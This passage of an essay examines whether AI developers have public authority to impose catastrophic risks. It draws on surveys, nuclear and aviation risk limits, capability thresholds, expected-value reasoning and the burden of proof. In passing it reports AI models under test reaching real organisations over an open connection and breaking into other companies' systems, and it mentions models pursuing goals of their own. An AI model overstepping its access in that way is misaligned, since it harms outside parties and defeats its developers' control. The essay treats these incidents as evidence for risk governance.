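Surveys are cheaper and reach a broader sample. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted it on September 24–28, 2026. Asked about the pace of AI development, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

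The main result does not depend much on the wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that recorded "not sure" as an answer. Sixteen percent were not sure, but 63% still said "too quickly". Another 19% thought the pace was about right, a smaller share than in the AP-NORC survey, so some of the AP-NORC respondents who gave that answer may have had no firm view. In a May survey by YouGov (2026), 71% thought AI was advancing too fast.

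It is harder to say what these people were objecting to. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may worry about jobs or electricity bills rather than mass death, and may have no opinion about any particular model. In another poll, Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful to rapid AI development, even though the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed. Voters disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

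In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, the best-known demand that developers obtain public support. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. They ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

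The signatories list public support separately, which implies that scientists could not authorise superintelligence on their own, even if they all thought it safe. The one-sentence statement does not specify which public must agree, how large a majority is needed or who would measure it. The signatures do not settle these questions, because the signatories were self-selected.

The institute also has a poll of 2,000 American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to a summary quoted under a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development, and 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe. An organisation campaigning for a ban has an interest in such a result, but independent pollsters have found broadly similar results.

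Surveys like these are more useful for refuting a claim of public consent than for obtaining consent. A company that said the public supported its current pace would be wrong, at least about Americans. Even if the figures were reversed, they would show only how people answered a short question one week, without hearing the evidence.

### Using a product is not agreeing to its risks

More than a billion people use AI. A company that takes this as implied consent to the risks assumes, as Wong notes, that the values people act on in the market also guide their judgement of public risks. Surveys of Americans suggest otherwise. Pew Research Center found that use of chatbots had risen substantially since 2024, with about one adult in four using them daily, but that more people expected AI to affect them badly than well. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also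 reports rising use and worsening opinions. According to Gallup (2026), 47% of adults under 30 now think that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

A person can consistently use AI and object to the risk that its development poses. A student who stopped using a chatbot for homework would lose all of its benefit without noticeably changing the chance of a catastrophe. Some people use AI only because their employer requires it. At most, users accept the risks of the product they use, not those of a more powerful model still in training. People who never use AI have not accepted even the product's risks.

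David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. People who dislike a government can at least sometimes emigrate, but they can't move away from a risk to everyone.

### Being at a company's mercy

People can have reason to object to who controls a risk, even if the risk is small. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is not free, because the master could interfere at any moment. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people who can endanger others at will and with impunity dominate them in the same way, even if harm is unlikely.

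The main example is the testing of self-driving cars in Arizona. Companies had moved their tests there from states with stricter safety rules, such as California. Arizona law did not require anyone to consult residents, who could do little about the danger and had no comparable power over the companies. AI developers have a similar kind of power over the public, but it reaches much further.

Taken strictly, this objection might bring back the paralysis problem, since a neighbour can also make toast at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination comes in degrees. The degree depends partly on how hard it is to get away. A swimming pupil depends on a coach to decide which risks to take but can usually find another coach, whereas nobody can move out of range of a global catastrophe.

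People can depend on a decision-maker without being dominated by it. Douglas and colleagues explain that power over others is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to both sides, limit it, or if the people at risk have told the decision-maker to act for them and can hold it accountable. By this test, the developer of a self-driving taxi dominates pedestrians, whom only traffic law protects, but not the taxi's passengers.

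Douglas and colleagues also think that a developer's ethical obligations can stop dependence from turning into domination. This seems too generous, because a kind master may also feel obliged to be kind and still dominate his slaves. An obligation limits a company's power only if somebody else can enforce it. A safety framework that the company can rewrite whenever it likes therefore doesn't limit its power over the public, however strict the current version is. Binding rules would answer this objection but not all others, since a company under full public control could still take a foolish risk.

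### What American pre-release testing authorises

The closest thing the United States has to official permission began with an executive order in June 2026. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

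The government can therefore block a release in practice, which no survey or assembly can do. But officials who examine a model and raise no objection have not necessarily decided to permit its release. They may have judged the danger acceptable, run out of time, or looked only for certain threats, and the public cannot tell which. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. For a republican this secrecy is a serious defect, because unpublished standards transfer some of the company's arbitrary power to officials instead of removing it.

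The review also comes late. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, so a check before release might never have applied to it. The arrangement is a useful safeguard, but it does not authorise companies to train dangerous models or run them internally.

### People abroad and people not yet born

If Congress passed an excellent law and well-informed Americans supported it, their agreement could authorise a danger confined to the United States. But Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a disaster that spread through the world's computer networks would also harm people who had no vote. Other governments can keep a product out of their markets, but that would not protect their people from its worst effects.

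A treaty would have much broader authority, especially if its members could veto or inspect the most dangerous projects. It would still be imperfect. Some governments do not represent their own people, and Wong expects countries to disagree about what makes a decision legitimate. These problems are a reason to involve more governments, but they do not justify one country acting as if it had everyone's permission.

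Future people cannot take part in any procedure, and Wong calls their explicit consent an impossible requirement. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to their consent are confused and give no reason to restrict heritable genetic engineering. If so, their lack of consent is no reason to forbid a risk, but nobody can claim their approval either. Today's decision-makers are better compared to a trustee managing a child's money, who may make sensible investments without asking but may not gamble the fund for personal gain. If people survived a catastrophe, later generations would have to live with the damage, and today's decision-makers would have been acting on their behalf.

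### Innovation without permission

The best argument against requiring the public's permission is that people have rarely sought it before introducing important technologies. Nobody held a world vote on the printing press, electricity or the internet, and billions of people with no say in them have benefited. Refusing permission also harms people without their consent. If a new model would bring forward a cure, some patients will die during the delay.

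*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that other considerations can override the need for states and citizens to consent to solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The case for overriding consent is stronger here than for an AI company in at least one respect, because solar geoengineering responds to a danger that already exists.

The history of technology is good evidence against requiring consent for innovation in general. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because the public did eventually gain control over most technologies, even if late. Cars, for example, were on the roads long before seat-belt laws. Most uses of AI can also be regulated late and need no special permission. But the argument against requiring consent fails for the few decisions whose worst result would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

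The patients' claim is harder to answer because delay does harm them, and any public authority should take that seriously. This is a reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't justify letting the company that would profit from the cure decide alone. People are often willing to accept burdens for the common good if they trust whoever is asking. Asveld describes research on biobanks, which store blood samples for medical research. Many donors wanted to help other people and future generations, but several said they would be less willing to donate if a company asked.

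### The least a company should do

Nobody can obtain everyone's permission, so a norm requiring it would be useless. A company can still be expected to seek the broadest legitimate authority available. At present that means a national legislature or a regulator with the power to refuse, and an international agreement if governments make one. That authority should cover training and internal use as well as release, and should follow published rules. Surveys and assemblies can inform the authority's decision but cannot replace it.

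The company should also not leave the decision solely to people with a financial or political stake in going ahead. Executives and investors know a great deal about the technology and should be heard, but someone without such a stake must be able to block the decision. A government that sees AI mainly as a race with a rival should not have sole control either.

Where no adequate authority exists, a company cannot create one by itself, but it can publicly ask for one and refrain from lobbying to weaken it. Ortutay and Sanders report that some leaders of frontier developers are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. That is a step towards seeking authority, but the same leaders still make the decisions until the regulation arrives. Until then, they could give a veto to outsiders who own no shares and whom they cannot dismiss. The public would then depend less on the goodwill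 of the people who profit, although this would not amount to public consent.

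## How much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit

A regulator that can refuse permission must decide when to refuse it. It can limit the danger regardless of the benefit, as engineers set a bridge's weight limit regardless of the value of a lorry's cargo. Or it can weigh the expected harm against the expected good and allow more danger when there is more to gain. The taxi driver at the lifting bridge fails both tests, because the danger is great and the benefit, five minutes, is very small. The two tests can give different results when the benefit is enormous, as AI developers tend to think theirs is.

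### The British limits for nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) combines the two tests. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) sorts risks from nuclear sites into three zones. Risks in the top zone are unacceptable unless the circumstances are exceptional. Risks in the bottom zone are broadly acceptable, and inspectors do little more than check that the operator has estimated them properly. Risks in the middle zone are tolerable, which means that people are willing to live with them for some benefit, provided that the operator controls them and keeps looking for ways to reduce them. Most nuclear activities are in this zone.

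| Risk from radiation accidents at a site | Broadly acceptable below | Unacceptable above |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person, on or off the site | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |

ONR applies separate, stricter limits to large accidents. It uses them as a measure of all the effects such an accident would have on society, including evacuations, contaminated land and food bans. Several of the philosophical theories had trouble explaining why one shared danger might be worse than many separate ones, but a regulator can avoid this problem by setting a separate limit.

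Whichever zone a risk is in, the law requires the operator to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep reducing the risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No court has said exactly what "grossly disproportionate" means. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten, which was suggested in evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. On that figure, an operator would have to fit a valve that prevents £1 million of expected harm unless it cost more than £10 million.

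The boundaries between the zones are ONR policy rather than law, apart from some legal limits on radiation doses, and ONR sometimes lets a site operate above the upper boundary. The typical case is an old store of nuclear waste. Its operator must show that there is no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk further in the short term, and must have a plan for cutting it later. This exception is for hazards that already exist and would remain if the site closed. It would not let a company create a new hazard because its product was valuable.

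The figures in the table come from the current rules. The regulator's draft revision, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR, July 2026), keeps all four. It renames the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level" because operators are not meant to treat that boundary as a target. The boundary only marks where inspectors stop pressing for improvements.

No AI company has to meet these limits, but they are a useful comparison. A 2% annual chance of human extinction would give each person a 2% annual chance of dying that way, 200 times the British upper limit for one person. It would also be 2,000 times the upper limit for large accidents, which begin at only 100 deaths. Scaling that limit down to keep the expected number of deaths the same would give a limit of about one in 8 trillion a year for an event that killed 8 billion people. No amount of testing could confirm a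 figure that small. A workable limit for extinction would have to be higher, and we could not determine how much higher from consistency with nuclear power alone.

### Aircraft and other industries

American aviation instead limits risk per flight-hour. According to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would therefore have at most about a 1 in 13,000 chance of such a failure. The total danger this rule permits grows with the amount of flying. That is reasonable for aircraft, because the benefits grow too and other aircraft can keep flying after one crashes.

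Some countries also set stricter limits for new hazards than for existing ones. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* gives the Dutch limit as one in a million a year for new facilities and one in 100,000 for existing ones. One reason for the difference is that making something safe while designing it is usually cheaper than rebuilding it afterwards. Another is that nobody yet depends on a plant that hasn't been built. Both reasons apply to an AI model that a company has not yet trained.

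### Why AI companies use capability thresholds instead

Frontier developers rarely set limits like these. Their safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that companies had set for cyberattacks. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach the "Critical" level was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model crossed the threshold set by Magic, a smaller developer, if it made breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker.

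Two companies came closer to describing risk itself. Google defined its threshold in terms of additional expected harm "at severe scale" but gave no number. Meta started from outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and worked back to the abilities a model would need to cause them.

Companies have good reasons to prefer capability thresholds. A developer can measure a model's abilities by giving it tasks, but it has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency. Even the nuclear regulator, ONR, leaves security out of its numerical scheme, because an intelligent adversary acts deliberately, unlike a failing pump. The same difficulty arises with AI, since much of the danger comes from people who would misuse it, and perhaps from models that pursue goals of their own.

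Still, capability thresholds leave out much of what determines risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that an ability mainly indicates that some harm is possible. Its likelihood and severity also depend on who wants to cause it and what defences they would meet. Suppose that 100 people a year try to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 1% a year. If the company then makes the model free and 10,000 people a year try, the chance rises to about 63%. The model's abilities have not changed, so it would still be on the same side of any capability threshold.

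Without a limit on acceptable risk, it is also hard to tell whether safeguards are adequate. If the company in this example added a filter that stopped 99% of the 10,000 attempts, the chance of a successful attack would fall from 63% to about 1% a year. That would still be 100 times too high if the limit were 1 in 10,000.

Tests of a model's abilities also miss the company's own mistakes, such as the open internet connection that let Anthropic's models reach real organisations. A company can follow its framework exactly without saying how large a chance of disaster it will accept.

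### Weighing expected harm against expected good

The usual way to weigh harms and benefits is by expected value. We multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Suppose a project has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with a loss of L, and otherwise brings a benefit of B. Its expected value is (1 − p)B − pL, so it is worthwhile if p is less than B/(B + L). If the loss is 99 times the benefit, for example, any risk below 1% is acceptable. The main difference between weighing risk against benefit and setting a fixed limit on risk is that, with weighing, a larger benefit justifies a larger risk, and a large enough benefit could justify any risk short of certainty.

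Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of GPT-5 killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Hardly anyone would approve a product that was certain to kill 8,000 people. But an expected-value calculation must also include the benefits. If hundreds of millions of people used the model, it might well save more than 8,000 lives through better medical advice. Releasing it would then have the higher expected value, unless there were a safer way to get the same benefit.

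Häggström also hesitates to rely on the figure because expected value calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast outcome lead to conclusions like that of Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven was worth more than any earthly pleasure. Crossing the street, for example, could conceivably set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Häggström thinks the chance is greater than one in 10³⁰. Some estimates of how many people might live in the future, if humanity spreads through space, are so large that even a risk of one in 10³⁰ comes to trillions of expected deaths, so someone who took these calculations literally could never cross the street.

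This is a good reason not to judge risks of one in a million or less by expected value alone. The objection matters much less at 2%, or at the 10 to 25 percent that Amodei once suggested. People often face probabilities of that size, and nobody calls it Pascalian to refuse an operation with a 10% chance of death. The objection also applies to benefits. A developer relies on the same kind of multiplication when it justifies a large risk by a remote chance of ending all disease and poverty.

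Counting future people, as Greaves and MacAskill do, makes extinction look much worse. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour, since the deaths of everyone alive would be bad enough. Counting future people can also weigh against caution, because they would be the main beneficiaries if AI could prevent extinction from some other cause.

Expected value also does not account for who gains and who loses, so Hansson asks for a fair exchange of risks instead. Governments often disregard this distribution in ordinary policy because people who lose from one road or tax may gain from the next, but a person killed in a catastrophe cannot benefit from later policies.

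Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis, which puts expected gains and losses on one scale, is poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. Planners dealing with climate and disaster risks use one alternative, which is to test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does reasonably well in most of them. For AI, this method would probably favour steps that a company could reverse, such as a limited release, over publishing a model's weights.

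### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI in 2023, proposes a "Faust parameter". It is the highest chance of existential catastrophe that someone would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson writes that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

By the formula above, anyone who would accept a risk of at most 2% must value the benefit at about one forty-ninth of the loss. Even if the loss is only the 8 billion people now alive, the answers would have to be worth about 163 million lives. Some scientists may believe that they are, but people who have never wondered whether P equals NP are unlikely to agree.

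Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He also reports a better argument for the 2%. Humanity already faces dangers such as nuclear war and the collapse of ecosystems, and AI might help to prevent them. Suppose these dangers have a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century, and AI adds a separate 2% risk. Humanity would be safer with AI if it cut the risk from the other dangers to below about 8.2%. But if the other dangers posed only a 2% risk to begin with, AI would have to eliminate them entirely to break even.

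The argument is sound if AI reduces the other dangers that much. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at well over 2% even before AI, but added that AI had certainly not lowered it. He gave the AI race about a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. This 2% is his estimate of the risk, not his Faust parameter, which is the risk he would accept. These figures support going ahead only if there is no safer way to get most of the protection, such as narrower AI systems or a slower programme.

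Nuclear regulators face a similar argument when an operator dismantles an old plant. The work can temporarily raise the risk in order to remove a much greater hazard, so a strict limit applied at every moment would leave the hazard in place. Regulators therefore allow periods of higher risk under certain conditions. According to a draft from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the operator should have suitable controls, a way to reverse the situation or recover control if something goes wrong, and monitoring to confirm that its assumptions still hold. Inspectors should also be wary if the operator keeps extending the dangerous period. A company that wants to accept danger from AI now in order to remove other dangers later could reasonably have to meet the same conditions, though a way to reverse the situation or recover control would probably be the hardest to provide.

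One objection is that Faust staked only his own soul. A Faust parameter is a personal preference, and people's preferences will differ for good reasons. A patient with a year to live might accept far more than a 2% risk for a chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy baby might accept almost none. People could each follow their own figure if the risk affected only those who chose it, but a risk of extinction has to be the same for everyone. Taking the average would still expose the baby to more risk than its parents would accept. Aaronson's figure is the risk he would accept himself, and it does not justify a company taking a 2% risk with anyone else's life.

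### Small risks taken many times

A limit of 2% means little without a unit. Häggström points out that if Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, the same reasoning would presumably cover GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each of n releases carries its own independent risk p, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each release carries a 2% chance of extinction, the cumulative chance is about 18% after ten releases and passes one half at the 35th (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). The leading companies together could make that many releases in a few years. Someone who agreed to a 2% chance of extinction for the benefits of AI would then have been exposed to a chance of about 50%.

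The calculation assumes that each release carries a separate risk. If the 2% instead reflects doubt about one fact common to all the releases, such as whether a certain training method is safe, then a few successful releases would be evidence that it is, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But newer models are usually more capable, so the risk may grow. If it began at 0.01% and doubled with every release, it would stay under the 2% limit for the first eight releases and exceed it on the ninth. The success of the first eight would then be little evidence that the ninth was safe.

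The unit determines how much total danger a limit allows, as these examples show, again assuming independent risks:

| Limit on the chance of catastrophe | Example | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% per release | 35 releases | 51% |
| 2% per company, in total | 5 companies | 10% |
| 2% per year for the whole industry | 10 years | 18% |
| 2% per year for the whole industry | 100 years | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 per year for the whole industry | 100 years | 1% |

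Limits on the risk of each release are the easiest to apply, because a company has to make a decision at each release anyway. But they don't limit the number of releases, and a company could divide one large step into several smaller ones and use the full allowance for each. These limits also don't cover dangers that arise before release, as in the Hugging Face attack, which came from a test.

A limit on each company's total risk would stop a developer from using a new allowance for every model. But the public's risk would still rise whenever a new company entered the field, and an existing company could get a second allowance by setting up a subsidiary. Britain's nuclear limits have a similar gap, since they apply to each site and total risk grows with the number of sites. The gap matters less for reactors, because an accident at one rarely harms everybody who lives near another, whereas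 every company's extinction risk falls on everyone.

Annual limits count internal use as well as releases, and they let people compare AI with other hazards. But they have to be very low if people expect to live with the technology for generations. They could also hide a short period of great danger, since a company might run a reckless experiment for one week and report that its average risk for the year was small. ONR's draft warns inspectors not to accept a justification that relies only on averaging risk over a longer period. When a company publishes a model's weights, the danger continues in all the years that follow, and all of that later risk should count against the limit for the year of publication.

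The most logical way to limit a risk to everyone is to set one total for the whole industry and have an authority divide it among companies. If the total were 2% and the industry expected 35 equally dangerous releases, each release could carry a risk of about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700. Companies would argue about their shares, but without a common total, each could stay within its own limit while the danger to the public kept growing.

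### Saunders's tenfold margin

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders would ideally want developers to prove that the risk was below an acceptable level, however useful the system was. But Saunders fears that nobody will understand AI systems well enough to do this, and so settles for weighing risks against benefits, with a strong bias towards caution.

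Under this proposal, a company should not impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. It would have to count the costs to the rest of society, examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and have independent people review its assessment. The benefits would also have to exceed the risks by a wide margin. A ratio of 1.1 to 1 would not be enough, but 10 to 1 might be if the company was confident that its estimates were not wrong by a factor of ten.

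The margin is a sensible correction for optimism. People who have spent years building something tend to overestimate its value and underestimate its faults. If a company considers many projects, a good number of those that narrowly pass an even-handed test will have passed only because of a mistake. Requiring equal rigour would also stop a company from weighing a detailed risk assessment against a vague hope of curing cancer.

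However, Saunders's condition about errors is very hard to meet. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, jokes about having reached the 2% estimate of doom by taking the geometric mean of the roughly 50% that worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1% that other friends would. Those two figures differ by a factor of 500. A tenfold margin can't protect anyone from an error that large. (How a company could narrow the range is a question about evidence.)

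A company could use the most pessimistic credible estimate instead. If that estimate were 50%, the expected deaths would be 4 billion, and the benefit would have to be worth ten times that, or 40 billion lives. Almost nothing could pass, so the test would work much like a fixed limit. People would then argue about which estimates are credible, and those with extreme views would have great power over the result.

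If the company uses a lower estimate of the risk, a large enough promised benefit can still outweigh it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone comes to 8 million expected deaths, so with the tenfold margin the benefits would need to be worth 80 million lives. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a developer that expected its model to cure most cancers within a decade could claim to meet the standard. Yet Saunders, discussing the first nuclear test, thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. That judgement seems right, and the tenfold margin does not explain it, so the standard also needs a limit on the risk itself.

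Saunders's factor of ten also differs from the one in British nuclear regulation because it applies to the whole project rather than to individual safety measures. A nuclear operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost ten times what it is worth. A very useful AI model might pass Saunders's test, with benefits fifty times its risks, and still be needlessly dangerous because another month of work would have halved the risk at little cost. A developer should have to pass both tests, since the more beneficial its product is, the less pressure Saunders's test puts on it to make the product safer.

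### Who should set the limits

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments set a goal of defining when the risks from frontier AI would be severe without adequate safeguards. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that no single authoritative set of thresholds yet existed. They think thresholds should be numerical, so that people can see when a model is getting close to one. They propose estimating the risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked factors with probabilities for how each factor affects the next.

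Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. The factors include how convincing AI makes the messages, how well it tailors them to each victim, how many the criminals can send and how good the defences are. Analysts would estimate the probabilities from model tests and evidence about real crime, and update the result as either changed. Unlike a capability threshold, the result would depend on whether there were 100 attackers or 10,000. It cannot show how much phishing, or how large a chance of something much worse, people should accept, and Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive figure.

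Ziosi and colleagues describe other proposals that would keep capability thresholds but use detailed scenarios to tie them to numerical levels of risk. A public body might decide, for example, that the chance of an AI-assisted attack killing more than 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Experts would then work out which abilities would break that limit, given how many people had access to them and which safeguards were in place, and developers would test for those abilities. This approach seems the most promising because it uses measurements that companies can already make but doesn't let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

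A law can also use thresholds to decide which companies it covers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, discuss thresholds based on computing power or numbers of users, above which a developer might have to disclose information or accept outside assessment. They call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself if it stops being useful. Crossing one of these thresholds gives a company more duties, but the thresholds don't specify when it should stop.

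Britain is arguing about who should set its limits on nuclear risk. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an overly cautious culture for disproportionate decisions, and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define what level of risk is tolerable. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, ministers promised that an independent expert panel would review the framework. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) planned to publish its revised principles by the end of the year, and to update its risk framework after receiving the panel's findings.

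The review is right that this is a political choice. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many deaths a supply of electricity is worth. Ministers are accountable to voters in a way that inspectors are not, but they might relax a limit to get reactors built quickly. An independent panel helps if it publishes its reasons, since ministers would then have to explain why they didn't follow its advice. Some of the proposals that Ziosi and colleagues collect would also involve the public, for example through panels that represent different groups.

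For AI, the same division of work would have experts estimate the risk and a public authority set the limit. The company should do neither alone, because it gains from a low estimate and a high limit. Until an authority sets a limit, a developer should publish the highest chance of catastrophe it is willing to impose, along with the period and activities it covers. The public would not have agreed to that figure, but regulators and competitors could challenge it, and the company would find it harder to raise the figure quietly if a profitable model's risk exceeded it.

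## What a developer must show, and to whom

A limit on risk is useless unless somebody can tell whether a company is within it. There may be no good evidence on whether the risk from a new AI model is low or high. What happens then depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer must wait if it has to show that the model is safe enough, but if the burden is on critics, it may go ahead until they can show that the model is dangerous.

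### Who has the burden of proof

Courts usually expect whoever brings a complaint to prove it, and there are good reasons to ask the same of people who object to a technology. Nobody can prove that a disaster will never happen, so a company that had to refute every disaster people could imagine would be unable to release anything, and the people its products would have helped would suffer from the delay. A demand for proof can also amount to a ban if nobody knows how to meet it.

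The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is stronger when the harm could be catastrophic. The developer has the model, the test results and the people who built it, while outside critics cannot test an unreleased model. If critics had the burden, a company could protect itself by not looking for dangers, since tests it never ran could not count against it. A company that waits too long can still release the model later, but it may be unable to undo a mistaken release.

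*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the booster rockets feared that rubber seals would fail in the cold. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe, but this time the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. They could not, partly because no shuttle had ever launched at such a low temperature. Under pressure from NASA, their managers approved the launch, and all seven crew members died.

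The "big bang, low bar" principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take a warning seriously. One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. But the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. Another objection is that anybody could block anything by claiming that it might end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recommends considering how credible the source of the warning is, and adds that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny.

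A sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof. Critics should first have to describe a believable way for the disaster to happen, which would rule out most far-fetched fears. The developer should then have to show that the risk is acceptably low. Critics of frontier AI have already met their burden, since some of the developers' own chief executives have described such disasters and models under test have broken into other companies' systems.

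### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists of the Manhattan Project accepted this burden, at least among themselves. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the energy released might spread the reaction around the world. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against this in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. The project's physicists had done the essential calculations before the test.

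The report compares the energy that the burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Even on assumptions that favoured ignition, the losses were larger, so the reaction would die out. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still called for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

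Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, can imagine having accepted the test because the evidence was overwhelming, but would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker. The physics was good, but nobody outside the secret project could check it, and good physicists make mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a bomb tested in 1954 that designers at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, predicted would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. The designers understood the relevant theory and knew that the stakes were high, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

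### The safety reviews of particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some theories allowed that these collisions could create strangelets, clumps of a hypothetical form of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of the same. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, stars would explode more often than they do. On this basis, a 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

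The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that a risk of 2 in a billion a year was less reassuring than it sounded. If the collider ran for ten years and a disaster would kill 6 billion people, that risk amounts to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious figure in another review allowed for 60,000. Both figures were upper limits, not best estimates, and the other review relied mainly on theoretical arguments that its authors thought conclusive. Kent argued that the limits alone did not justify going ahead, although some physicists had said that they did. Ord and colleagues note that Kent also found misstated probabilities in different versions of the reviews.

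A more basic flaw came to light in 2005. Reviewers had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that cosmic-ray collisions were harmless. But even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone studying the question would be on a planet that had survived, and would see much the same evidence as we do. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. The collider was probably safe all along, but it had run for five years before anyone noticed the flaw in the safety argument.

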